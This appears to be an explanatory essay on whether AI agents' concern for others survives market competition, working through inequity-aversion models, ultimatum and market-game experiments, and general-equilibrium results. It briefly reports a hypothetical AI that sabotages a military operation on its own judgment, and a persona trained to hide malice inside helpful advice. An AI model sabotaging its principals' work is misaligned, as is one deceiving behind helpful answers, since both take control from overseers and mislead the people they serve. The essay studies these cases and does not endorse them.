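# Do Prosocial Dispositions in AI Agents Survive Market Competition?

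## What would it mean for an agent's concern for others to survive competition?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take actions as well as write text. The program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of available actions, such as searching a catalogue, sending an offer or paying a bill. The model writes its next step, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model then writes another step. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. These agents are starting to buy, sell and bargain for their principals, sometimes against one another. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of Claude negotiating for one person with an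 AI agent representing someone else.

Developers also try to make these models considerate of other people, but there is an old reason to doubt that this will matter much in a market. People share money with strangers in some experiments. Yet in laboratory markets for a simple, well-defined good, almost everyone behaves as if they cared only about their own earnings, as Fehr and Schmidt (1999) point out in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. Whether AI agents' concern for others will survive competition depends partly on what kind of concern it is and partly on what we mean by "survive".

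### How an agent gets its disposition

A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency to give up some of one's own gain to benefit others. In an AI agent, this tendency can come from more than the model. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) count both the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the scaffolding around them as part of an AI system's character. The scaffolding includes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts.

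The easiest way to give an agent a disposition is through its prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gave some agents neutral descriptions and others an altruistic or fairness-focused persona, then had them bargain over 100 tokens. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. Whoever controls the prompt can add a disposition in a line or two and delete it just as quickly.

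Training goes deeper, and *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full recipe for it. The recipe begins with a constitution, here a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements about character. A "teacher" model receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while a smaller "student" model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then shifts the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. In the last stage, the student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it further on those texts.

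The researchers trained eleven personas into three open models. One was a "loving" assistant with a deep love for all living beings, and another was a "misaligned" one that hides malice inside helpful-looking advice. The trained personas held up better than prompted ones against adversarial prompts meant to break the role. This is only weak evidence about bargaining, because the tests were chats with models of four to eight billion parameters and no money was at stake. The malicious persona also shows that the same training can remove an agent's concern for others.

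Large developers also use written constitutions in training. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution plays a crucial role in how it trains Claude, and they hope Claude will have "genuine care and ethical motivation". They want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". An agent that follows this will not lie to a seller, but the passage doesn't require it to leave the seller a bigger share. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and its models follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of pursuing that goal autonomously.

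Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that developers should go further and build agents that sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. It adds that the link between these documents and what models actually do is unclear. In Forethought's experience, models are more prosocial than the documents would suggest, especially OpenAI's.

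### Kinds of concern

"Concern for others" covers several preferences, which can lead to opposite actions. Economists call a preference other-regarding when a person's choices depend on what others receive as well as on the person's own payoff. "Preference" here means that the choices are consistent enough to be described by a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. This definition doesn't require feelings, so it also applies to software.

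Altruism is the simplest case. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, define an altruist as someone whose utility rises when another person receives more, whatever that person has done and however much they already have. In the one-parameter version in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), utility equals one's own payoff plus a weight times the other player's payoff. A player with a weight of 0 is selfish, while one with a weight of 0.5 would give up a dollar whenever the other gained more than two dollars.

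Surplus is the total gain from a trade, which the price divides between buyer and seller. A person who cares about total surplus wants it to be as large as possible, regardless of who gets it, which corresponds to a weight of 1 in the formula just given. Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, usually stronger when one is behind than when one is ahead. Reciprocity means answering kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility, even when doing so will bring no future benefit.

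An experiment by Engelmann and Strobel, described in Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, shows that concern for people's total welfare can conflict with concern for equality. One player chose among three ways of paying three people: 14, 4 and 5; 11, 4 and 6; or 8, 4 and 7. The chooser received the 4 in every case, so self-interest gave no reason to prefer any option. The first option has the largest total and the last is the most equal. Of 30 students of economics and business, 60% chose the largest total. When Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated the game with 458 people, 56% of the economists did the same, but 51% of the non-economists chose the most equal split. Both choices can reflect concern for others, so a developer who writes "care about others" into a prompt has not yet specified which one the agent should make.

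### Putting a number on unfairness

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model expresses inequity aversion in one line. For two players with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the utility of player 1 is

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The formula takes player 1's own money and subtracts α for every dollar player 1 is behind, or β for every dollar player 1 is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, since a player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead.

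Suppose two players split 10 dollars into 8 and 2, and both have α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gap is 6, so the player with 8 has a utility of 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5, and the player with 2 has a utility of 2 − 1 × 6 = −4. The second player would rather both got nothing, which has a utility of 0.

Whether that matters depends on the rules. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split 10 dollars, and the other must accept the split. Each dollar the dictator gives away narrows the gap between them by two dollars, so it changes the dictator's utility by −1 + 2β. If β is 0.25, each dollar given is a net loss of 50 cents, so the dictator keeps all 10 dollars. If β is above 0.5, the dictator gives until the shares are equal.

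In the ultimatum game, the proposer suggests a split and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount. A responder with α = 1 who is offered s dollars out of 10, where s is less than 5, has a utility of s − (10 − 2s), or 3s − 10, and so rejects anything below about 3.33. A proposer with β = 0.25 who knows this will offer 3.33. The same proposer would give nothing as a dictator, so someone who saw only the ultimatum game might mistake the offer for generosity.

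People show a similar gap between the two games. According to Fehr and Schmidt's survey, dictators give away 10 to 25% on average, and their most common choices are zero and half. Proposers in the ultimatum game mostly offer 40 to 50%, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. The formula predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half, but many people give an amount in between.

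Researchers regard the dictator game as the purer measure of prosociality because the recipient cannot retaliate. But *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) also offers a rival explanation, that dictators share because they would feel bad about breaking the norm of an equal split. A language model could likewise have learned the norm for this game from human writing, without any wider tendency to help. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gives models task descriptions from experiments with people and varies the system prompt to see how much of the giving depends on it.

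When the player is an agent, x₁ is the principal's money rather than the agent's own. An agent with β = 0.6 that plays the dictator game with a principal's 10 dollars gives away 5 of them, which the principal may not have asked for.

### Four things that can survive or fail

A seller's agent might start out inclined to leave its customers a decent share of the gains from trade, then compete with a hundred rivals for a year. Whether its concern for customers survived could be a question about what the agent prefers, what it does, what outcomes the market produces, or which agents remain in the market.

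The agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes. An experimenter can check them outside the market, for instance by having the agent play a dictator game before and after the year of trading. The preferences fail to survive if further training changes them, as might happen when a developer rewards the agent for profit.

Even if an agent is concerned for others, there is a danger that its principal will override that preference and change what the agent offers, refuses and discloses. Often an instruction is enough. Askell and colleagues let businesses that deploy Claude adjust and restrict its default behaviour within Anthropic's policies. MacAskill and Davidson list rougher methods, including jailbreaking, splitting up a task, rewriting the system prompt and fine-tuning the model.

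A market's outcome consists of the shares that buyers and sellers get, the total surplus, and any externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the trade. Concern for others fails to survive in this sense when it has no effect on that outcome. Fehr and Schmidt stress in their survey that this can happen while the preference stays intact, because competition can make other-regarding goals "impossible or infinitely costly" to achieve. The same agents might still show concern for others in a dictator game played the same afternoon.

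Competition also acts through selection, in which types of agent that succeed in the market spread and those that fail disappear. Selection can replace the agents that hold a preference without changing any of them. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a model of exemplary character that sabotages a military operation because it judges the operation unjust. The military sidelines it and uses a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

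They also consider the general argument that competition and human instructions will together erase whatever character developers choose. They doubt that the erasure will be complete, because companies with very different cultures succeed side by side, some good behaviour costs its seller almost nothing, and constitutional crises are too rare for customers to reward or punish how an AI system acts in one. These are arguments rather than measurements, and they seem to fit the developers of leading models, of which there may be only a handful, better than a crowded market where agents quote prices all day and customers compare them.

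### When selfish trading does well

Calling a market outcome a failure requires a stated standard. Suppose a repair costs a garage 4 and a driver would pay up to 10 for it. The surplus is 6, and a price of 7 gives each side 3. If there are many drivers and even more identical garages, idle garages undercut busy ones as long as the price is above 4, so the price falls to 4. This is the competitive equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand when no trader can move the price alone.

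The driver now keeps the whole 6 and the garage makes nothing on the job. The outcome is efficient, because the repair still takes place and none of the surplus is lost, though by the standard of equal shares it is about as bad as a voluntary trade can get. A second driver, who values the repair at only 6, can now buy it too. At the "fair" price of 7, that driver would have gone without it, and a possible gain of 2 would have been lost.

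If each repair also sent waste oil into a stream and did 8 worth of damage to the people who live along it, the first driver's repair would still bring the traders 6, but the net result would be a loss of 2. The low price would make things worse by bringing in the second driver, whose repair would add 2 for the traders and take 8 from the people downstream.

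## Why can competition make fair-minded traders act selfishly?

The garages in the repair example undercut one another until the price had fallen to their costs, but the example assumed that their owners cared only about money. Owners who dislike unequal outcomes may cut their prices just as far, even though this leaves them no profit. Fehr and Schmidt proved in 1999 that in a simple version of this kind of market, traders who follow the inequity-aversion formula bid just as high as selfish ones, and one side gets the whole surplus. Yet the same formula makes the same people share fairly when only two of them are bargaining.

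The proofs cover the ultimatum game and two market games. A market game is a simple bargaining game in which several players on one side compete to make a deal with the other side.

### One proposer and one responder

In the earlier ultimatum-game example, a responder with α = 1 turned down anything below a third of the money. Fehr and Schmidt's first proposition gives the threshold for any α. If the proposer offers a share s of a surplus of 1, and s is less than half, accepting has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). The responder accepts only if this is at least 0, which means that s must be at least

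s′ = α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1/3 rejects offers below 20% of the surplus, and one with α = 0.75 rejects offers below 30%. The threshold rises towards half as α grows but never reaches it. Nobody rejects half or more, because a responder can only remove a gap in their own favour by destroying the entire surplus, including their own larger share.

Proposers with β above 0.5, who would share equally even as dictators, offer half. The others offer exactly s′ if they know the responder's α. Usually they don't know it, so they have to weigh the cost of a larger offer against its better chance of acceptance. People make near-equal offers even when the stakes are high. In an Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, the usual pattern held even though the sum was worth about three months' income to the players.

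### Several proposers

In the competitive version, several proposers make offers at the same time to a single responder, who can accept or reject the highest one. The winning proposer keeps the rest of the surplus and the other proposers get nothing. A random draw breaks ties for the highest offer.

Fehr and Schmidt's second proposition is that, whatever values of α and β the players have, at least two proposers will offer the whole surplus and the responder will accept it. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome, meaning the only one in which no player would gain by changing their plan and no player relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out.

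With more than two players, the formula compares each player with all the others and takes the average:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here n is the number of players, and each sum runs over everyone except player i.

Suppose two proposers and one responder are splitting 10 dollars, and everyone has α = 1 and β = 0.25. Both proposers offer 5, so a draw decides which offer wins. The winner keeps 5, the responder gets 5 and the loser gets 0. The winner is level with the responder and 5 ahead of the loser, so the winner's utility is 5 − 0.25 × 5/2, or about 4.38. The loser is 5 behind each of the others and has a utility of −5. Before the draw, each proposer's expected utility is therefore about −0.31. A proposer who raises the offer to 5.10 wins for certain, keeps 4.90 and has a utility of about 4.19.

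Proposers still have an incentive to raise their offers when the split is very lopsided. If both offer 9, the winner's utility is −3.13 and the loser's is −5, for an average of −4.06. A proposer who raises the offer to 9.10 gets −3.31, which is still negative but higher than that average.

The loser's utility is −5 at every offer, because the other two players always have 10 dollars between them. Holding back therefore makes a proposer more likely to end up with nothing, without making the outcome more equal for that proposer. With these preferences, winning with an offer of s dollars gives 1.875 × (10 − s) more utility than losing. For a selfish proposer the difference is only 10 − s, so in this example the fair-minded proposer gains almost twice as much from winning.

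The bidding ends when two proposers offer all 10 dollars. Neither can then do better by offering less, because the other's offer still stands. The result also holds when proposers don't know one another's preferences.

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, had already run this market game with nine proposers and one responder. Each group played ten rounds, and in all four countries the responder was getting the whole surplus after five or six. The researchers also ran two-person bargaining games in the same places. The results of those games differed from the selfish prediction everywhere and, unlike in the market game, varied between countries. For instance, responders in Ljubljana and Pittsburgh rejected offers more often than those in Jerusalem and Tokyo.

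The second proposition implies this result, but a theory of purely selfish traders makes the same prediction for this game. The market results alone therefore can't show that the proposers cared about fairness. The evidence for that comes from the bargaining games.

### Several responders

In the other market game, a single proposer makes one offer to several responders, who decide at the same time whether to accept it. If more than one accepts, one of them is picked at random to get the money. A fair-minded responder's choice here depends on what they expect the others to do.

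In a game with one proposer and two responders, again with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the proposer offers 1 dollar out of 10. If the other responder rejects the offer, rejecting it too gives a utility of 0, because everyone gets nothing. Accepting would give 1 − 8/2 − 0.25 × 1/2, or about −3.13, so the responder rejects. But if the other responder accepts, rejecting gives a utility of −5, because the other two players share the 10 dollars. Accepting gives an even chance of −3.13 instead of −5, so the responder accepts, although their preferences haven't changed.

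This is why the game can have several equilibria. In one of them every responder accepts anything, because each expects the others to, and the proposer offers nothing unless their β is very high. In others the responders hold out together for some positive share. They can hold out for s only if each of them would reject any smaller offer when all the rest reject it. A responder who breaks ranks and accepts s gets the money, is 1 − 2s behind the proposer and is s ahead of each of the n − 2 other responders. The responder is willing to reject if

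s − α(1 − 2s)/(n − 1) − βs(n − 2)/(n − 1) ≤ 0

Solving for s gives the highest offer that can last in equilibrium:

s_max = α / [(1 − β)(n − 1) + 2α + β]

If the responders differ, the one with the lowest value sets the limit, because that responder gives in first. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the denominator for two players is 0.75 + 2 + 0.25 = 3, so the limit is 1/3, the same as in the ultimatum game. For ten players, the denominator is 6.75 + 2 + 0.25 = 9, so the limit is 1/9.

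| Players | Responders | Highest sustainable offer | β above which the proposer offers half anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 27% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 5 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 9 | 11% | 0.90 |

The last column is (n − 1)/n. It rises with n because giving a dollar to one responder narrows the gap with that person by two dollars but with each of the others by only one.

A single selfish responder, with α = 0, lowers the highest sustainable offer to zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume, from ultimatum-game data, that about 30% of people have α = 0. If so, a group of five responders has an 83% chance of including at least one selfish responder.

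*On the Reliability of Reciprocal Fairness* (Güth, Marchand and Rullière, 1997) tested responder competition with one proposer, five responders and 50 French francs to divide. Each responder stated the smallest share they would take before seeing the offer. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept a share of zero, and another 9% would accept 2%. Offers averaged 15%, and none reached 25%. Proposers made these low offers even though they couldn't see how little responders had been willing to take in earlier rounds. Fehr and Schmidt warn that the experiment had few independent observations, and offers were still falling when it ended.

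### Adding one competitor at a time

Competition among nine proposers or five responders is intense. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) studied the effect of adding a single competitor. They had 238 students in Zurich divide 100 units of experimental money in each of 20 rounds, with new random partners each time. Some played the ordinary ultimatum game, while others played with two responders, five responders or two proposers. The responder facing two proposers could accept either offer, even the lower one.

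The researchers predicted the results using the mix of α and β values that Fehr and Schmidt had published in 1999, without adjusting it.

| Game | Selfish prediction | Fairness prediction | Average accepted offer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 0 or 1 | 43.4 | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 0 or 1 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 0 or 1 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
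| Two proposers, one responder | 98 or more | 98 or more | 77.8 |

Adding a second responder cut the responders' share by more than half. The selfish theory can't explain this drop because it predicts that even a lone responder will get almost nothing. The fairness theory predicts the drop well, though its figures for two and five responders are the highest of several possible equilibrium shares.

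Part of the drop is arithmetic. If half of all responders would reject a certain offer, a proposer facing one responder has a 50% chance of getting no deal. With two independent responders the chance is 25%, and with five it is about 3%. But responders were also less likely to reject low offers when they had to compete. All of them rejected offers below 10 in the ultimatum game, compared with between 50% and 78% in the games with competing responders.

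Fischbacher and colleagues asked the responders in each round what they thought their rivals would do. Those who expected every rival to reject were about 37 percentage points more likely to reject. Once the researchers took these expectations into account, the number of rivals had no clear effect of its own. This fits the theory closely but isn't quite proof, because nobody assigned the expectations at random, and a responder who wanted the money might have found it convenient to think that others would take it.

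Selfish players who gradually learn which choices earn them more could in principle produce some of the same results. In *Fairness and the Power of Competition*, an earlier version of the study, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2003) reply that results already differed considerably between the games in the first round, before anyone had been able to learn.

The fairness theory predicts poorly when there are two proposers. It implies that they should bid each other up to at least 98, but the winner still kept about 22. The researchers attribute this to mistakes. If rivals sometimes bid too low and responders sometimes pick the worse offer, a proposer can earn more by bidding less than 98, and the most profitable offers were around 65 to 70. A model that combined the fairness preferences with a single estimate of the size of people's errors came close to matching the full spread of offers in all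 four games. Errors alone could not explain the results, because a selfish but careless responder should reject more often when there are more rivals, since a rejection then loses them less money on average, but the students rejected less often.

### When one player can spoil the deal

In both market games, the players who face competition can't prevent inequality. A proposer who stops bidding leaves the surplus to the responder and a rival, and a responder who rejects a bad offer leaves it to the proposer and whoever accepts. Since inequality is unavoidable, even people who hate it try to end up on the better side of it. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant if and only if none of the competing players can punish the player on the other side by destroying some of the surplus.

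They illustrate this with a change to the game with several proposers. The responder may now accept any offer, not just the highest. The proposer whose offer is accepted can then complete the deal or withdraw, and withdrawing leaves everyone with nothing.

The option to withdraw makes no difference for selfish players, because no selfish proposer would withdraw from a deal that still pays something. But it does matter for two proposers who again have α = 1 and β = 0.25. One who has offered 9 out of 10 dollars has a utility of −3.13 if the deal goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and so withdraws. Such a proposer will honour an offer of up to about 7.33 and withdraw anything higher. A responder who knows this won't accept 9, and the bidding stops at 7.33 instead of 10. With nine such proposers it stops at about 8.89, because each proposer's gap with the responder is then averaged with eight other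 gaps.

Responders usually can't tell how strongly a proposer feels about inequality. A proposer with α = 4 and β = 0.6, competing against one rival, would withdraw any offer above about 5.74. No proposer would withdraw an equal split, since that would require a β above 1. A cautious responder may therefore prefer an equal split to a more generous offer that might be withdrawn, which gives proposers less reason to outbid each other.

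A purely altruistic proposer would never withdraw, because destroying the surplus hurts both the proposer and the responder. Suppose the proposer values each dollar that someone else receives at 50 cents, and has offered 9 out of 10. Going ahead is worth 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 to the proposer, while withdrawing is worth 0. The responder can safely accept even an offer of all 10 dollars from such a proposer. The limit on bidding in this game comes from some proposers' willingness to make everyone poorer for the sake of equality, which is not what most people mean by kindness.

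Fehr and Schmidt proposed the game as a test of their theory. They expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most goods markets, because a worker who accepts a low wage can still respond by working less.

### Shaked's objections

Shaked (2005) accused Fehr and Schmidt of claiming far more than they had shown. *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, which he calls a pamphlet, covers several parts of their work, including the two market games.

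Shaked points out that Roth and colleagues' rules kept the responder from acting on a concern for fairness, since the responder had to take the highest offer or nothing. A responder who was free to choose might prefer a smaller offer. With two proposers and a responder whose β is 0.7, for example, taking all 10 dollars gives the responder a utility of 3, while taking an equal split from the other proposer gives 3.25. If the responder's β is above (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of players, the only equilibrium is an equal split, however selfish the proposers are. The same is true when one proposer faces many responders, because a proposer with such a high β offers half. A single player can therefore bring about an equal outcome in each game, which Shaked argues contradicts the general principle Fehr and Schmidt drew from the games.

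In a reply also called *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2005) answer that many real markets, including almost every auction, oblige the seller to take the highest bid. They add that Fischbacher and colleagues let the responder choose freely, and competition still moved offers far from an equal split. They also note that the required β rises with the number of players, so an equal outcome becomes less likely as competition grows.

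Shaked seems to be right that "no single player can enforce an equitable outcome" is too broad for these games. It is true of players who have competitors, but a player without any may be able to enforce one. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 conclusion was more careful and mentioned only the competing players. The correction matters in practice because a monopolist's preferences can still affect the price when nobody else's do.

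He also objects to dividing the gaps by n − 1, which makes a proposer less likely to share as the number of responders grows. He sees no good reason to believe in this effect, and doubts that people are less likely to help the victims of a natural disaster because there are more victims. Fehr and Schmidt reply that the relevant number is how many people someone compares themselves with, which need not grow with the number of victims. They accept that the effect comes directly from their formula and say that this is why the formula explains the experiments.

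That last part of the reply is weaker, because a good fit to the data is a reason to keep an assumption but doesn't show that people average their comparisons this way. The 1999 paper notes that responders could sustain higher offers if they compared themselves only with the proposer. With α = 1, any number of responders could then hold out for a third of the surplus, as long as all of them did so.

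Shaked's remaining complaint is about the value Fehr and Schmidt chose for β. Ultimatum games show only that a proposer who offers half has a β of at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of the population were such people and gave them a β of 0.6. Had they chosen 0.84, the predicted chance of a competitive outcome with five responders would have dropped from 83% to 50%. Fehr and Schmidt call a value that high implausible. Someone with β = 0.8 would give up a dollar to hand 25 cents to a person who had less. In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, about 80% of responders were willing to take 2% or less.

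In 2009 Shaked and Ken Binmore conceded that the fairness theory is "no worse as a predictor" of the two market games than the assumption that people simply maximise money. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, treat this as settling the objection about markets. Matching the selfish theory is a modest result, but the fairness theory can also explain why one extra responder lowered the average accepted offer in Zurich from 41 to 19, which the selfish theory can't.

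Binmore and Shaked instead think that people arrive at the laboratory with a variety of social norms, and that the experimenter's description of the game triggers one of them. If that norm doesn't already produce an equilibrium, they expect behaviour to move towards one. Fehr and Schmidt answer that this explanation could fit almost any result after the fact, because it doesn't specify which norm a given description will trigger.

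### What carries over to AI agents

All of these experiments used people, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. The result about outbidding probably applies most widely, because it requires only that players prefer a position that pays more to one that pays less, whatever the split. Shaked notes in a footnote that it has little to do with inequity aversion. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2005) instead assume that people reward kind intentions and punish unkind ones, and they also find that two people tend to reach fair outcomes while competitive markets can produce extremely unfair ones.

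An altruistic agent would also outbid its rivals. If it values other people's money half as much as its principal's, it gains 0.5 × (10 − s) by winning with an offer of s dollars out of 10 rather than losing. That is less than a selfish agent would gain, but still positive. The gain disappears only when the agent values everyone's money equally. It then has no reason to outbid anyone, because it cares about total surplus, which is 10 dollars whoever wins. But if two ordinary agents were in the same market, they would still bid the offer up to 10 by themselves.

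An agent might also follow a fixed rule, such as never offering more than 60% of the surplus, instead of weighing outcomes. The proofs don't cover such an agent, since they assume that players choose the option they expect to best satisfy their preferences. In a market where only some agents followed the rule, those agents would mostly lose deals to the others. But if every competing agent ran on the same model and followed the same rule, nobody would offer more than the rule allows, and the rule could determine the price.

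Something similar might happen among responders. Nine copies of one model, each expecting the others to decide as it does, would have some reason to expect a refusal to be unanimous. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, they could refuse any offer below 11% of the surplus, but only if there were no selfish agent among them.

The results about holding out and withdrawing depend much more on the formula. Both rely on α, the dislike of being behind, which for an agent would mean disliking its principal doing worse than others. Developers who want considerate agents are more likely to train something like β or altruism. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people's β is never larger than their α, but this may not hold for a trained model. An agent with a high β and an α of 0 would accept any positive offer and never withdraw from a deal that left its principal with less than the other side. If it had competitors,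 its generosity would not affect the price.

The generosity could still matter where the agent has no competitors. The agent with β = 0.6 that gives away half the money in a dictator game would also offer half to a lone responder. But the formula requires a β above 0.67 when there are two responders, so the same agent would offer two competing responders only as much as it had to. If it compared its principal only with the responder it ended up dealing with, it would offer half however many responders there were. A developer can't tell from a two-player game which of these an agent will do.

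How close agents would get to the extreme outcome is also uncertain. In Zurich, people's mistakes left the winning proposer with about a fifth of the surplus. Agents that calculate more reliably might leave the winner less. Binmore and Shaked suspect that people in laboratories follow learned norms. If agents do the same with norms learned from human writing, they might behave differently depending on whether their instructions describe the situation as a market or as sharing.

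Fair-looking prices wouldn't show whether the agents cared about fairness either. In *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game*, Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2024) analyse selfish players who face competition on both sides. Each proposer has a separate sum to share, and each responder chooses one proposer without knowing what the other responders will do. If two responders choose the same proposer, one of them gets nothing. The best offer may attract several responders, so a somewhat lower one can be worth choosing, and proposers don't have to offer their whole sum. With two proposers and two responders, both proposers offer exactly half.

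## When do traders' values affect prices in a large market?

The market games above had a handful of players and one sum of money. Most markets have many goods and so many traders that no single trader can noticeably move a price. Such traders are price-takers, who choose the best basket of goods they can afford at the given prices. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, worked out which kinds of concern for others leave a price-taker's purchases unchanged. These include most of the standard forms of altruism, envy and inequity aversion.

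### Why a considerate shopper buys the same things

The condition they found is separability. A person's preferences are separable if the way they rank baskets for themselves never depends on what other people consume or can afford. In symbols, their utility has the form

U = V(m(own basket), other people's baskets, everyone's budgets)

Here m is the person's internal utility, the satisfaction they get from their own goods alone, and V rises whenever m rises. The person may care a great deal about others, but this doesn't affect whether they prefer apples or pears.

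Suppose a shopper has 12 dollars, apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, and the shopper's internal utility is the number of apples times the number of pears. The best basket is 6 apples and 3 pears, with an internal utility of 18. If the shopper is inequity-averse, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a neighbour has an internal utility of 30, this basket leaves the shopper 12 behind and gives a utility of 18 − 12 = 6. A basket of 4 apples and 4 pears has an internal utility of 16, which leaves the shopper 14 behind and gives only 2. The first basket is also better if the neighbour has 10, since it gives 18 − 0.25 × 8 = 16 and the second gives 14.5. An altruist who adds half of the neighbour's 10 gets 23 from the first basket and 21 from the second.

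All of these shoppers buy 6 apples and 3 pears, as a selfish one would. Their purchases don't change what the neighbour gets, so they can affect only their own internal utility, which they want to increase. Some of them might like to give the neighbour money, but they can't do that by buying fruit at a fixed price.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a person's demand varies smoothly with prices and income and never depends on other people, the person's preferences must be separable. So nobody can detect separable concern for others from what a price-taker buys. A developer who tried to check a buying agent's values by reading its order history would find the same orders whether the agent was caring or selfish.

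The result also assumes that the shopper wants to spend the whole budget, so it doesn't cover someone with a β above 1, who would buy less than a selfish person when ahead.

### The ego-economy

*Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, by Heidhues and Riedel, is one of the papers behind the joint work. It compares an economy of people with separable preferences to an "ego-economy", in which the same people own the same things and have the same internal utility but care about nobody else. Each person demands the same goods in both economies at any given prices, so supply equals demand at the same prices, and the two economies have the same competitive equilibria.

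This equivalence assumes that firms maximise profit. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that owners with social preferences might not want maximum profit. For example, if many small shareholders envied one large shareholder, they could vote for lower profits.

Economists call an outcome efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium among selfish traders is efficient. The theorem applies to the ego-economy, so the real economy's equilibrium is efficient in material terms, meaning nobody can get more internal utility without someone else getting less. But people who care about one another may all prefer a different outcome.

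Heidhues and Riedel give an example with two altruists, each of whom adds 0.9 times the other's internal utility to their own. There are 2 units of each of two goods, and internal utility is the cube root of the product of the amounts a person has. If the first altruist owns everything, no trade takes place because the second has nothing to sell. The first then has a total utility of 1.59 and the second has 1.43. Moving 0.1 units of each good to the second raises these totals to 1.73 and 1.60. Judged by internal utility alone, any split is efficient if each person has as much of one good as of the other. Judged by total utility, each person must also have between 0.84 and 1.16 units of each good.

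A gift that would solve the problem between two people may not solve it among three. In a case adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two rich people have one unit each, a poor person has nothing, and each rich person values a unit in the poor person's hands at two thirds of a unit of their own. A rich person who gives alone loses 1 and gains only 2/3, so neither gives. Both would be better off if both gave, because the poor person would then have 2 units and each giver's utility would rise from 1 to 4/3.

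Under the second welfare theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth through lump-sum transfers, which don't depend on what anyone buys or sells. When people have separable concern for one another's internal utility, the theorem still holds as long as any increase in total resources could be shared so that everyone gained. Extreme hatred violates this condition. If two people each subtract twice the other's satisfaction from their own, any goods they consume make at least one of them worse off than if both had nothing. Destroying all the goods is then efficient, but no market would produce that outcome.

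### Four exceptions

Preferences that aren't separable can change demand directly. A person who wants a larger car than their neighbours have, or the same brand of shoes as their friends, will change what they buy when those people do. Concern for status and fashion can therefore move prices even though each buyer is a tiny part of the market.

People whose preferences would otherwise be separable can lose that property under uncertainty. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the food they have. The farmer can swap food in one kind of year for food in the other at one to one, and a selfish farmer would choose 8 units in each. But a neighbour will have 12 units in a wet year and 4 in a dry one. Moving one unit from the dry year to the wet year lowers the farmer's average satisfaction by only about 0.006, because 8 and 8 was the best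 material plan and small changes around it matter little. The move also shrinks the average amount by which the farmer's satisfaction falls short of the neighbour's by about 0.086, so with α = 1 the farmer makes it. The farmer's plan now depends on the neighbour's. Heidhues and Riedel also show when this exception disappears. If the economy's total resources are the same in every state of the world and people dislike risk, everyone insures fully in the selfish equilibrium, so the gaps between people are the same in every state. Under a mild further condition, the selfish equilibrium then remains an equilibrium.

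A public good, such as a flood wall, benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. A selfish person stops contributing when another dollar would bring them only a dollar of benefit. At that point, giving slightly more or less would barely affect the contributor but would help or harm everyone else, so an altruist gives more and a spiteful person gives less.

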